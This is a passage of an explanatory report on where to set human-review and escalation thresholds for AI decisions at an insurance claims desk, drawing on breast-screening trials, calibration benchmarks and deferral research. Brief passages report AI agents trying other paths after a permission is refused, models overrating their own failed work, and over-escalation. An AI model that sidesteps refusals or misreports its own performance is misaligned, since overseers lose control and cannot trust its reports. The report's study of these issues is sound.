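In MASAI, the AI also never cleared a woman by itself. One or two radiologists read every scan, whereas the claims desk is choosing between one reviewer and none. The trial is therefore good evidence for lighter checking of low-risk cases, but only indirect evidence for releasing them without human review.

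### Alerts after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study combined sorting with the person-first arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and either could choose to use a viewer with AI support.

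In that viewer, the AI tagged the least suspicious scans, 56.7% of all examinations, as normal before anyone read them. It also flagged the most suspicious 1.5%, but hid the flag unless a radiologist judged the scan unsuspicious. An alert then appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, while recalling about the same share of women. The viewer showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 women turned out to have cancer, or about one for every 11 alerts, which is a high yield for a warning system. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some.

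Radiologists found much less in the scans tagged normal. Among the 154,891 such scans in the AI group, they found 20 cancers, or about one in 7,700. They also recalled 1,905 women from those scans, almost none of whom had cancer. Reviewers can overturn right results as well as wrong ones, and where the AI is rarely wrong, needless corrections may outnumber useful ones. The calculation of escaped errors in the first section omits these needless corrections, so the desk should also count the correct results that its reviewers overturn.

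The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with neither label, and 99 seconds for those in the alert group. Reading every normal-tagged scan once, at the average of 39 seconds, would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. For the alert group, the median time works out to about 18 minutes per cancer, although a few long readings could make the true figure higher.

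The shorter readings may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had classed as normal, about one in 4,300, which is almost twice the rate in the AI group. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways, but it fits the worry that people look less carefully at something labelled safe.

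The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists could choose which viewer to use. Some read the scans tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. This put the more suspicious scans in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues call this bias severe. They dropped their planned analysis and reweighted the data to compare similar radiologists and similar scans. Their checks support the adjusted result, but a randomised trial would not have needed this adjustment. Some of the authors also work for Vara, which makes the system.

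PRAIM counted the cancers found but has not yet counted those missed. MASAI counted interval cancers, so its evidence on missed cancers is stronger. Some of the additional cancers in PRAIM were early growths that may never have become dangerous. The rate of these growths rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000.

### Leaving the low-risk cases unread

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would have been 16.7% above the comparison group, compared with 17.6% when every scan was read, and recalls would have been 15% below it. In the claims desk's terms, the AI would have released more than half of all cases, and 20 known cancers would have been missed.

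The true number of missed cancers could be higher. The calculation includes the cancers that radiologists found among these scans, but not those that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The change wouldn't cause those misses, but they do affect whether the total number of escaped errors is tolerable. The model also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as accurately as before, even though all of them would be doubtful cases.

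*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation with a less favourable estimate. The AI would read every examination first and pass only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. This would reduce human reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers the programme had actually found. Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on the error budget, and measuring it more accurately would not settle the question.

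### Seventeen workflows in Aberdeen

The Scottish GEMINI study assessed 17 ways of using one AI system in breast cancer screening, all on the same 10,889 women (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*). Two radiologists read every scan as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If the AI recommended a recall and the radiologists didn't, the scan went to a further human review. This happened 1,345 times and led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 cancers. Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds.

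The researchers ran only that check on live cases. They simulated the other half of their main workflow, which saves time by having the AI replace the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first that a scan is normal. Together, the two halves would have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer readings and almost no change in recalls.

The saving is "up to" 31% because it depends on how many people settle each disagreement. It is 31% with one person, 25% with two and 19% with three. Sossavi and colleagues found a similar pattern across 13 studies with about a million examinations. Sorting cut the initial readings by 44% to 70% while detection stayed level, but replacing one of the two readers with AI could move work to the people who settle disagreements. Most of those studies were simulations on old scans, so they can't show how radiologists behave when the AI changes their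 workload.

In GEMINI, the AI also did not read 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use, and a software fault kept almost 5,000 more from reaching it. An insurer should expect similar gaps with handwritten invoices and damaged files, and needs staff to handle the cases that the AI can't score. Several of the study's authors worked for the AI's vendor or another AI company, though the team analysed the data in a workspace separate from the vendor.

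No large randomised trial has yet compared sorting with the person-first arrangement, but one has begun. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in December that recruitment for EDITH was under way in the UK. University of Warwick's *Information for the public* describes three randomly chosen groups. In the first, two experts read each scan without AI. In the second, the AI looks for missed cancers after an expert has read the scan. In the third, the AI rates the scan beforehand, and one expert reads it if the rating is low and two if it is high. The organisers plan to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres and will measure interval cancers, workload and recalls. At least one person will look at every image, so EDITH won't test release either.

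### When a person and an AI beat either alone

These studies mostly compare AI support with two radiologists. An organisation that already has an accurate AI needs to compare the person and AI together with whichever does better alone, which is a harder test. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, allows part of this comparison.

| Who read the scans | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
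|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| One radiologist and AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 4.84 | 3.1% |

One radiologist with AI found more cancers than the AI alone, but recalled about 46 more women for each additional cancer found. Whether the pair did better than the AI depends on how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer, which the study's data can't show. An insurer must likewise weigh wrong payments against delays to correct ones.

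Combining two opinions can help a great deal if they rest on different evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one opinion is available and it is positive, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both opinions are positive and independent, the chance is 83.1%.

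People often treat opinions as independent when they aren't. Suppose a clerk and the AI both read a smudged invoice as $900 when it says $400. The clerk grows more confident because the AI agrees, even though both were misled by the same smudge. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of it.

In their model, the gain from showing a person the AI's answer equals the value of the new information in it minus the loss from using it badly. The person and the AI each see some of the available clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision measures how good a source is, and is higher when its estimates vary less around the truth. For a person who treats the AI's answer as independent, the expected squared error is

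error = 1/T + 2 × overlap × precision of the AI / T²

where T is the sum of three precisions, those of the AI, of the person, and of what anyone would assume before seeing the case. The second term grows with the overlap. If each of the three precisions is 1, the person alone and the AI alone both have an error of 0.50. Together they do as follows.

| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Error if the person allows for the overlap | Error if the person ignores it |
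|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Three quarters | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Nine tenths | 0.49 | 0.53 |

When a person and an AI share none of their evidence, the pair does much better than either alone. If they share three quarters of it and the person ignores the overlap, the person gains nothing from the AI. If they share nine tenths and the person still ignores the overlap, the pair does worse than either would alone. A person who allows for the overlap always gains something, though not much when most of the evidence is shared.

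A more accurate AI can do better alone than with a person. If its precision rises to 3 and the overlap is a quarter, the AI alone has an error of 0.25, the person alone 0.50, and the pair 0.26. The person still knows something that the AI doesn't, but double counting adds more error than that knowledge removes. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, AI alone will eventually be the most accurate option.

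That conclusion concerns accuracy only, and the model leaves out an insurer's duty to explain a refusal and the possibility of the AI failing in a new way. The model is also theoretical, with one human bias and no data of its own. As evidence, Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions because the radiologists combined the predictions poorly with their own knowledge. They also cite gains in medical imaging and customer support, so the evidence is mixed. A 2025 method by Agarwal and colleagues for choosing when to show people AI advice does not require modelling their behaviour, but Amin and colleagues note that its central assumption usually fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence.

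The model describes a person who sees the AI's answer and combines it with a private judgement. Sorting doesn't depend on how well people do this, because the AI's score determines who works on a case and need not influence what they conclude. If the AI is better on some cases and people are better on others, sorting can produce better results than either would alone. Eisemann and colleagues cite an analysis of past scans in which this happened when the AI decided the cases it classified with high confidence and radiologists decided the rest. This may be why sorting has done well in screening while studies of AI advice give mixed results, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

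The claims desk should give reviewers evidence that the AI didn't have. A clerk who rings the hospital brings new information, while one who rereads the AI's summary has almost the same information as the AI.

### Arrangements for the three classes

Class A gets release with audit, because its errors already fit the budget and are cheap to correct.

A full review of the AI's Class B drafts would miss 18 of the 72 errors, twice the budget. Suppose instead that a clerk works out every payment before seeing the AI's figure, and that clerks get 5% wrong, independently of the AI. The clerk and the AI would both be wrong on about 4 payments. Their figures would differ on about 155, and a second clerk would settle each of those.

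The number of errors that escape then depends largely on the second clerk. If second clerks settle nine disagreements in ten correctly, about 19 errors escape, which is no better than with the drafts. At 97%, about 8 escape and the desk meets its error budget. The higher rate may be achievable, because the second clerk knows that something is wrong and has two amounts to compare. But if half of the AI's errors come from documents that mislead the first clerk in the same way, 36 wrong payments pass without any disagreement.

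The desk can reduce disagreements by sorting the payments. In the earlier example, the 900 payments that the AI scores as most doubtful contain 60 of its errors, and the other 900 contain 12. Clerks work out the doubtful payments themselves first and check the AI's drafts for the rest. If they still catch 75% of the errors in the drafts, and second clerks still settle 97% of disagreements correctly, about 9 errors escape and disagreements fall from 155 to 99. As in MASAI, a person still checks every case, and the score determines how thorough the check is.

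On these figures, sorting saves no labour in class B compared with a full review. The checks take about 317 hours a month and cost $15,200, more than the $14,400 for reviewing every draft, but they prevent 63 errors, worth $25,200. If the desk reviewed only the 450 most doubtful payments, it would be about $800 a month better off but 36 errors would escape, so the stricter budget costs little for what customers gain. The catch rate assumed for the safer half is doubtful, given how quickly the German radiologists read scans tagged normal. Once the AI makes fewer errors in that half, the desk can start to release those payments.

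In class C, the AI may collect and organize the medical records, but the clerk reads them directly and enters a decision before seeing any AI opinion. If the clerk refuses cover and the AI finds grounds to pay, the software shows the relevant pages and sends the file to a second clerk. It raises no alert when the clerk grants cover, because for the insurer the serious harm comes from wrong refusals. The German alerts also worked in only one direction.

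If the AI objects to 20 of the 200 files, the second readings take 10 hours and cost $480 a month. They pay for themselves if they prevent one wrong refusal every three and a half years. If the first clerks wrongly refuse 0.2 patients a month, the number that a full review would leave at the rates assumed earlier, the alerts have to reverse half of those refusals to meet the class's budget of 0.1. They can do so only if the AI examines the original records independently, because an AI that starts from the clerk's notes will tend to repeat the clerk's mistakes.

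## Setting the escalation threshold

The class B arrangement divided the 1,800 payments in half by the AI's doubt score, but the halfway point was a guess. The desk can calculate the threshold from two amounts it already knows, the cost of a review and the cost of an error. The desk also needs the probability that a particular result is wrong, which usually comes from the AI itself and is often unreliable.

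### Comparing a review with an error

If the desk releases a result, its expected loss is the chance of error times the cost of an error. If it escalates the case, it pays for a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer corrects every mistake and makes none. The desk should then escalate when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

The escalation threshold is the chance of error at which the expected loss equals the cost of a review, so it is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $8 and an error costs $400, the threshold is 2%. A payment with a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of $20, which justifies the review. At a 1% chance the expected loss is $4, and the desk should release the payment.

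| | Class A: record changes | Class B: payments | Class C: refusals of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $8 | $8 | $24 |
| Cost of an error | $20 | $400 | $20,000 |
| Escalation threshold | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| Confidence needed for release | 60% | 98% | 99.88% |

The AI gets 1.5% of record changes wrong, so hardly any will reach a 40% chance of error, and the desk can release almost all of class A. In class C the AI's confidence must exceed 99.88%, a figure it cannot express if it reports confidence in whole percentages.

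The AI's average error rate on class B payments is 4%, twice the threshold, so the desk would have to review them all if they had the same doubt score. It can release some without review only because the errors are concentrated in payments with high doubt scores.

| Payments, ranked by the AI's doubt | AI errors | Error rate | Cost of reviewing them | Loss a perfect review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
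| 450 most doubtful | 48 | 10.7% | $3,600 | $19,200 |
| Next 450 | 12 | 2.7% | $3,600 | $4,800 |
| Remaining 900 | 12 | 1.3% | $7,200 | $4,800 |

On these figures the halfway line was about right. But releasing the last 900 payments lets 12 errors get through, and the class B budget allows only 9, because the cost rule finds the cheapest threshold without considering the budget. Reviewing those 900 would cost at least $600 for each error prevented, so an insurer that reviews them anyway is treating a wrong payment as costing more than the $400 recorded in its accounts. That may well be justified, since customers bear some of the harm, but the insurer would do better to raise the error cost openly and recalculate. Only a test on real cases can show whether a threshold keeps a class within budget.

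The rule comes from research on pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an item (engineers call this the reject option), and showed how the system's error rate depends on how often it declines. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining is a fifth as bad as an error. The system should then answer only if it is more than 80% sure, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The desk therefore needs accurate estimates mainly around its threshold. In class B, it needs to know whether a payment has a 1% or a 3% chance of error, but it doesn't need to distinguish 20% from 40%.

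Published tests of AI models tend to use much lower confidence thresholds than the desk needs. *Answer or Abstain* (2026), which connects Chow's rule to these tests, mentions thresholds of 75% and 90%, which treat an error as 4 or 10 times as bad as declining to answer. At the desk, an error costs as much as 50 reviews in class B and 833 reviews in class C.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

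Now suppose that the class B reviewer is 85% reliable. That could mean two different things, and the thresholds that follow are far apart.

If a reviewer checks the AI's results, corrects 85% of the errors and leaves every correct result alone, review prevents only 85% of the expected loss. The threshold therefore rises slightly, to 8 / (0.85 × 400), or about 0.024.

The reviewer might instead ignore the AI's result, decide the case from scratch and be right 85% of the time. An escalated payment then costs $8 plus a 15% chance of a $400 error. Escalation saves money only if the AI's chance of error exceeds 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17, a threshold seven times as high.

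If 100 payments each have a 10% chance of error, the AI alone would get 10 wrong. The reviewer who checks would reduce that to 1.5, which saves $3,400 for $800 of work. The reviewer who decides afresh would get 15 wrong, so the desk would spend $800 to add $2,000 of errors. The difference comes from the 90 payments that the AI got right, which only the reviewer who decides afresh can turn into errors.

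Most real reviewers are somewhere in between. They catch some errors and also "correct" a few results that were right. If a spoiled result costs as much as any other error, one formula covers every case:

threshold = (cost of a review / cost of an error + spoil rate) / (catch rate + spoil rate)

The spoil rate is the share of correct results that the reviewer makes wrong. With a catch rate of 85% and a spoil rate of zero, the formula gives a threshold of 0.024. A spoil rate of 2% nearly doubles the threshold to 0.046, and a spoil rate of 15% raises it to 0.17.

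*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that when reviewers decide cases afresh, review raises accuracy only if they are more accurate than the AI on the escalated cases. The AI's accuracy on all cases is the wrong comparison, because escalated cases are harder for it. The paper tests this rule on a model that predicts river temperature, where the break-even reviewer accuracy was 93.05%. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3% with simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time.

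In class B, the AI is right on 89.3% of the 450 most doubtful payments, 97.3% of the next 450 and 98.7% of the rest. If the figure from a clerk who is right 95% of the time replaced the AI's, accuracy would rise in the first group and fall in the other two. This is a good reason to send disagreements to a second clerk, as the class B arrangement does. The break-even rule also leaves out the cost of the review, which raises this clerk's threshold from 0.05 to 0.07.

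### Learning to defer

These formulas assume the reviewer is equally accurate on every kind of case. But a clerk may read foreign invoices better than the AI and handwritten ones worse. A single threshold would send both kinds to the clerk whenever the AI's confidence was low, even though the clerk would help only with the foreign ones.

Learning to defer trains a model to choose between answering a case itself and handing it to a particular expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train one part of the system to predict the answer and another to decide whether to hand the case over, using past cases that include samples of the expert's decisions. Because the training covers the expert's mistakes as well as the model's, the system can learn to keep a case it is unsure about when the expert would probably get it wrong.

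Training has to include a penalty for handing a case to the expert. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) applies one penalty whenever the expert is wrong, plus a fixed penalty for consulting the expert. This is the same sum as for the reviewer who decides afresh, except that the chance of a human mistake varies from case to case.

The method suits a large, stable operation with good records. The insurer would need many past payments for which it knows both the clerk's decision and the correct one. It would also have to retrain the system when experienced clerks leave, because the system learned those clerks' strengths. For a desk with 1,800 payments a month, separate thresholds for a few kinds of invoice would probably bring much of the benefit with far less work.

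### How far to trust the AI's confidence

Chow's rule assumes that the system has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that this is rarely so in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best balance between mistakes and reviews. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of result.

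DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that overstating confidence by a constant amount moves the effective threshold by that amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If the class B AI overstates its confidence by three points, a payment it rates 98% safe is 95% safe. The desk then releases payments with expected losses of up to $20 to avoid an $8 review.

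In practice, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be much larger than three points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how AI agents answer questions, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. If an AI were equally overconfident about payments, a result that just qualified for release would carry an expected loss of $72 instead of $8. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. Across models from six companies, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, so a threshold based on stated confidence alone would have missed many of them.

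AI models can overrate or underrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (2026), AI agents estimated how well they had done on programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself scores in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than ten points, although its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had overrated itself by about 20. An insurer that had adjusted its threshold to offset Opus 4.8's overconfidence would have made the effect of Opus 5's underconfidence worse by keeping that threshold after upgrading.

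Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with a minute per question and internet access. Five models did worse than someone who guessed at random and always stated 25%, and the worst was one of Google's most recent models.

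Good calibration is possible, at least on some tasks. Decision models are AI systems that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. *GLiDE* (2026) reports that the confidence of one such model differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Its answers with more than 90% confidence were right 97.4% of the time, but the remaining 2.6% is still too high an error rate for release in class B. The average gap was also larger on questions of knowledge, at 7.5 points, than on language tasks, at 1.8.

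That variation seems to be typical. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared how well several such models detect false statements in AI output. The choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A vendor's calibration figures are therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a model will be on an insurer's own invoices.

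### Ranking cases and repairing the scale

Confidence figures can rank cases usefully even when they are badly wrong as probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, it put its chance of success at 62% on average but solved 10%. Still, it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and only 5 of the other 70. Predicting success on an unsolved problem is harder than judging a finished payment, and nine successes are few, so the exact figures won't carry over to an office, but the distinction between ranking cases and estimating probabilities will. A desk with time for 450 reviews can send the 450 most doubtful payments as long as the figures rank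 them well, but it needs accurate probabilities to decide whether 450 is the right number to review.

The desk can use its own records to correct the AI's stated confidence. It collects finished payments whose correct amounts it knows, groups them by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group. If 30 of 1,000 payments with a stated confidence of 99% were wrong, the desk treats "99%" as 97% and escalates new payments with that rating. If the AI is more overconfident about foreign bills than domestic ones, each kind needs its own correction.

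Instead of correcting the AI's figures, the desk could give each kind of case its own cut-off. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared the two approaches for a small decision model and found almost identical savings. This makes sense because correcting the scale within a group doesn't change the order of its cases, so any cut-off on the new scale matches one on the old scale. Correcting the scale lets the whole desk use one cut-off, while separate cut-offs require someone to maintain a table.

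### A test on river temperatures

Signals other than confidence may also predict errors, but the river study by Yu and colleagues suggests caution about combining as many as possible. Water above 18°C can harm salmon in the Columbia River, and their model used weather and river flow to predict whether the water would exceed that limit on a given day. They then compared ways of choosing which predictions an expert should check.

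Yu and colleagues assigned a loss of 1 unit to a review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed hot day. If the reviewer is always right, these values give two thresholds. When the model predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a missed hot day, so an expert should review the prediction if the chance of error exceeds 1/100, or 0.01. When it predicts a hot day, the only possible error is a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3, or 0.333. An insurer could likewise set separate thresholds for proposals to grant and to refuse medical cover. If wrongly granting cover cost $2,000, the threshold for a $24 review would be 0.012, ten times the threshold for a refusal.

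Yu and colleagues also estimated the chance of error from six groups of signals, including how much several models disagreed and how far a day's readings lay from the training data. This estimate ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but decisions based on it cost more.

| Method | Cost per day | Share of days reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence with Chow's rule | 0.416 | 31.0% |
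| Six-signal estimator | 0.567 | 44.0% |
| No review, predictions adjusted for the unequal costs | 0.596 | 0% |
| Review of every day | 1.000 | 100% |

The estimator had to distinguish a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance after training on 1,195 days, of which about 98 contained errors. That is too few errors to learn such small differences from, and the estimator sent many safe days to review. Two learning-to-defer methods did even worse, at 1.048 and 1.310, but Yu and colleagues tested them with simulated experts and without retraining the underlying model, so this was not a full trial of the approach.

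Plain confidence worked best because this model was already well calibrated. The six-signal estimator had a lower cost than plain confidence for six of 12 other models. For a model that Yu and colleagues had deliberately made overconfident, it cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. But a much simpler correction, based only on the model's confidence and which answer it gave, did about as well across the 12. An insurer should therefore recalibrate the model's confidence before paying for more signals.

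The study covers one fairly easy task, with invented costs and simulated reviewers. A model using only the month would have been right more often than the one tested. However, the difficulty with small probabilities is likely to be worse at the claims desk, because the class C threshold is about an eighth of the lower river threshold and the desk handles only 200 refusals a month. With so few cases, the desk could not build a score that would justify releasing a refusal without review.

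### Letting the AI decide when to ask

An organisation could skip the calculation and tell the AI to ask for help when it needs it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models from four families decide when to ask. They used records of real human decisions on hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, with a set of moral dilemmas as an extra check. Each model predicted the human decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had received a loan. The researchers varied the hint to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

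The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to above 100%. GPT-5-mini, at 53%, would release a payment with a 47% chance of error and risk $188 to save $8. Llama 3.3 70B was above 100%, so on the fitted trend it would escalate more than half of its cases even with perfect accuracy. It would send most of class A to reviewers. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

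DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used each model's behaviour to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

They also tried to correct the models' choices, treating an error as four times as bad as an escalation, so that escalating is better when accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini initially made the better choice in 64.7% of cases. Stating this weighting in the prompt raised the figure to 75.8%, allowing more reasoning raised it to 73.2%, and doing both raised it to 87.1%. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, neither change did much alone, but together they raised the figure from 62.0% to 78.8%.

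Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. After training on worked calculations, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in essentially 100% of cases, including those about films, which were not in its training. Without the accuracy hint, it chose correctly in about 84% of cases. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact accuracy matters most, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

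Training had taught the model to multiply two numbers and compare the result with a third, which ordinary software can do without training. The model still lacked a good estimate of its own accuracy. The claims desk should therefore have the AI supply a score, correct that score using the desk's records, and have separate software apply the threshold. Instructions in the prompt are a poor substitute, even when the model responds to them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B used its confidence to decide when to abstain, but followed stated thresholds only in part. An extra point of confidence offset a rise of only two thirds of a point in the threshold.

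The models in *Act or Escalate?* are no longer current, but tests of later ones show similar problems. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 15,000 questions with different penalties for a wrong answer. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so the right response was to decline. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 61% for the older GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, against 80% for GPT-5. Its overall score, which weighs errors by their penalty, was slightly lower than GPT-5's. Letting models reason for longer also led to more correct answers but fewer proper refusals. A plain reminder that they could decline helped all four models tested with it, while an instruction to weigh the risk of each question helped two of them a lot and the other two very little.

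More recent models can also be too certain in some cases and too cautious in others on the same task. In *NIBench* (2026), a test on brain imaging research, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both 73.1% accurate overall when they had the data. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 judgements and too cautious in 11. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly called one claim undetermined although its own statistical analysis supported the claim. A single adjustment to a threshold can't correct both kinds of error.

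### Triggers that ignore confidence

A confidence threshold cannot catch a wrong result that has a high confidence score, so the desk also needs rules that send certain cases to a person whatever their score. Software outside the AI should enforce these rules, because agents may try to get around them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, notes that agents try other paths after someone refuses a request.

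**Irreversible actions.** *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far they can be undone. An action is fully reversible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An address change usually meets all three conditions until the next letter goes out. A payment fails the second because the desk needs the customer or the bank to return the money. A refusal letter fails the third as soon as the patient reads it.

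This test would stop every payment if applied strictly, so the desk also has to consider the size of the possible harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that combines the two, blocking some actions outright, approving low-risk ones automatically and passing the rest to a person. The insurer might apply its confidence threshold to payments up to $5,000 and escalate every larger one.

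Waghmare and Sufi replayed their rules on 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained planted attacks. Their gate would have stopped all 29 harmful actions they could trace, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have stopped 18. The gate caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. It also required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, at least as often as the simpler rule, so it would not reduce reviewers' work. The classes are open to dispute, since only 75 ratings matched the draft list when one of the researchers rated 148 tools with AI help.

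An AI can be confident about a kind of input it has never seen. Yu and colleagues added a detector that measured how far each day's readings lay from the training data, then applied their river model to ten new measuring stations. The model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but using its confidence alone sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. The detector flagged every day at every station. Reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming a perfect reviewer with unlimited time.

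The detector flagged the new rivers as unfamiliar but could not identify which predictions were wrong, so it saved no work. If the insurer took over 600 payments a month from a company with different forms, a similar detector might send all 600 to reviewers, which would take 100 hours. The desk should plan for that workload before the first form arrives, and use the reviewed cases to recalibrate the AI so that it can later release some payments without review.

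**Disagreement between checks.** Two systems that reach different answers can't both be right. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on legal citations. They had to choose which of several court rulings fitted a passage, and in 1,670 of 5,314 items none did. Six generative models, which write text, still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those items. The most cautious decision model did so in 30%, but it declined to answer 26% of the items that had a right answer. The best generative model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed.

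At the claims desk, a second system could calculate each payment from the original invoice, and any payment for which the two results differ would go to a clerk. This trigger would miss errors that both systems share, such as those from a faulty rate table.

**Missing data.** *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured necessary details in 300 programming and database tasks and gave AI agents a way to ask about them. The agents completed 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information, but 4% to 24% when they had to notice the gaps and ask. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%. Newer models may do better, and training improved a smaller model in the study, but the insurer need not rely on the AI's judgement for the plainest cases. Ordinary software can check whether a medical report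 is absent or a policy number is blank, and hold the claim until someone supplies it.

Such a check won't find every gap. In HiL-Bench, 42% of the gaps were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. Software can also catch some contradictions, such as a treatment date before the policy began, but a check for blank fields won't detect that a customer's letter is ambiguous.

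A customer may ask for a person, or a clerk may want to take a case out of the automatic process for reasons that no score captures. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which the language model can propose a handover, but a fixed policy determines whether it happens, based on a running count of the customer's requests. This avoids a transfer every time someone mentions an agent, but it could also force a patient to ask repeatedly. For a refusal of medical cover, one clear request should therefore be enough.

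Some organisations change their thresholds when reviewers are busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its escalation rules when staffing is tight. The insurer could reasonably do the same for doubtful payments, since the harm caused by waiting should count when setting that threshold. But a patient who has asked for a person should get one however long the queue is.

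## Testing the threshold before release

As class B showed, an escalation threshold based on costs alone can break the error budget. The threshold applies to one case at a time, while the budget limits the average error rate across all the results the desk releases. If every released payment had a 1.9% chance of error, just under the class B threshold, each release would save money, but together they would produce nearly four times the errors the 0.5% budget allows. If most had a 0.1% chance, the desk would be well within the budget.

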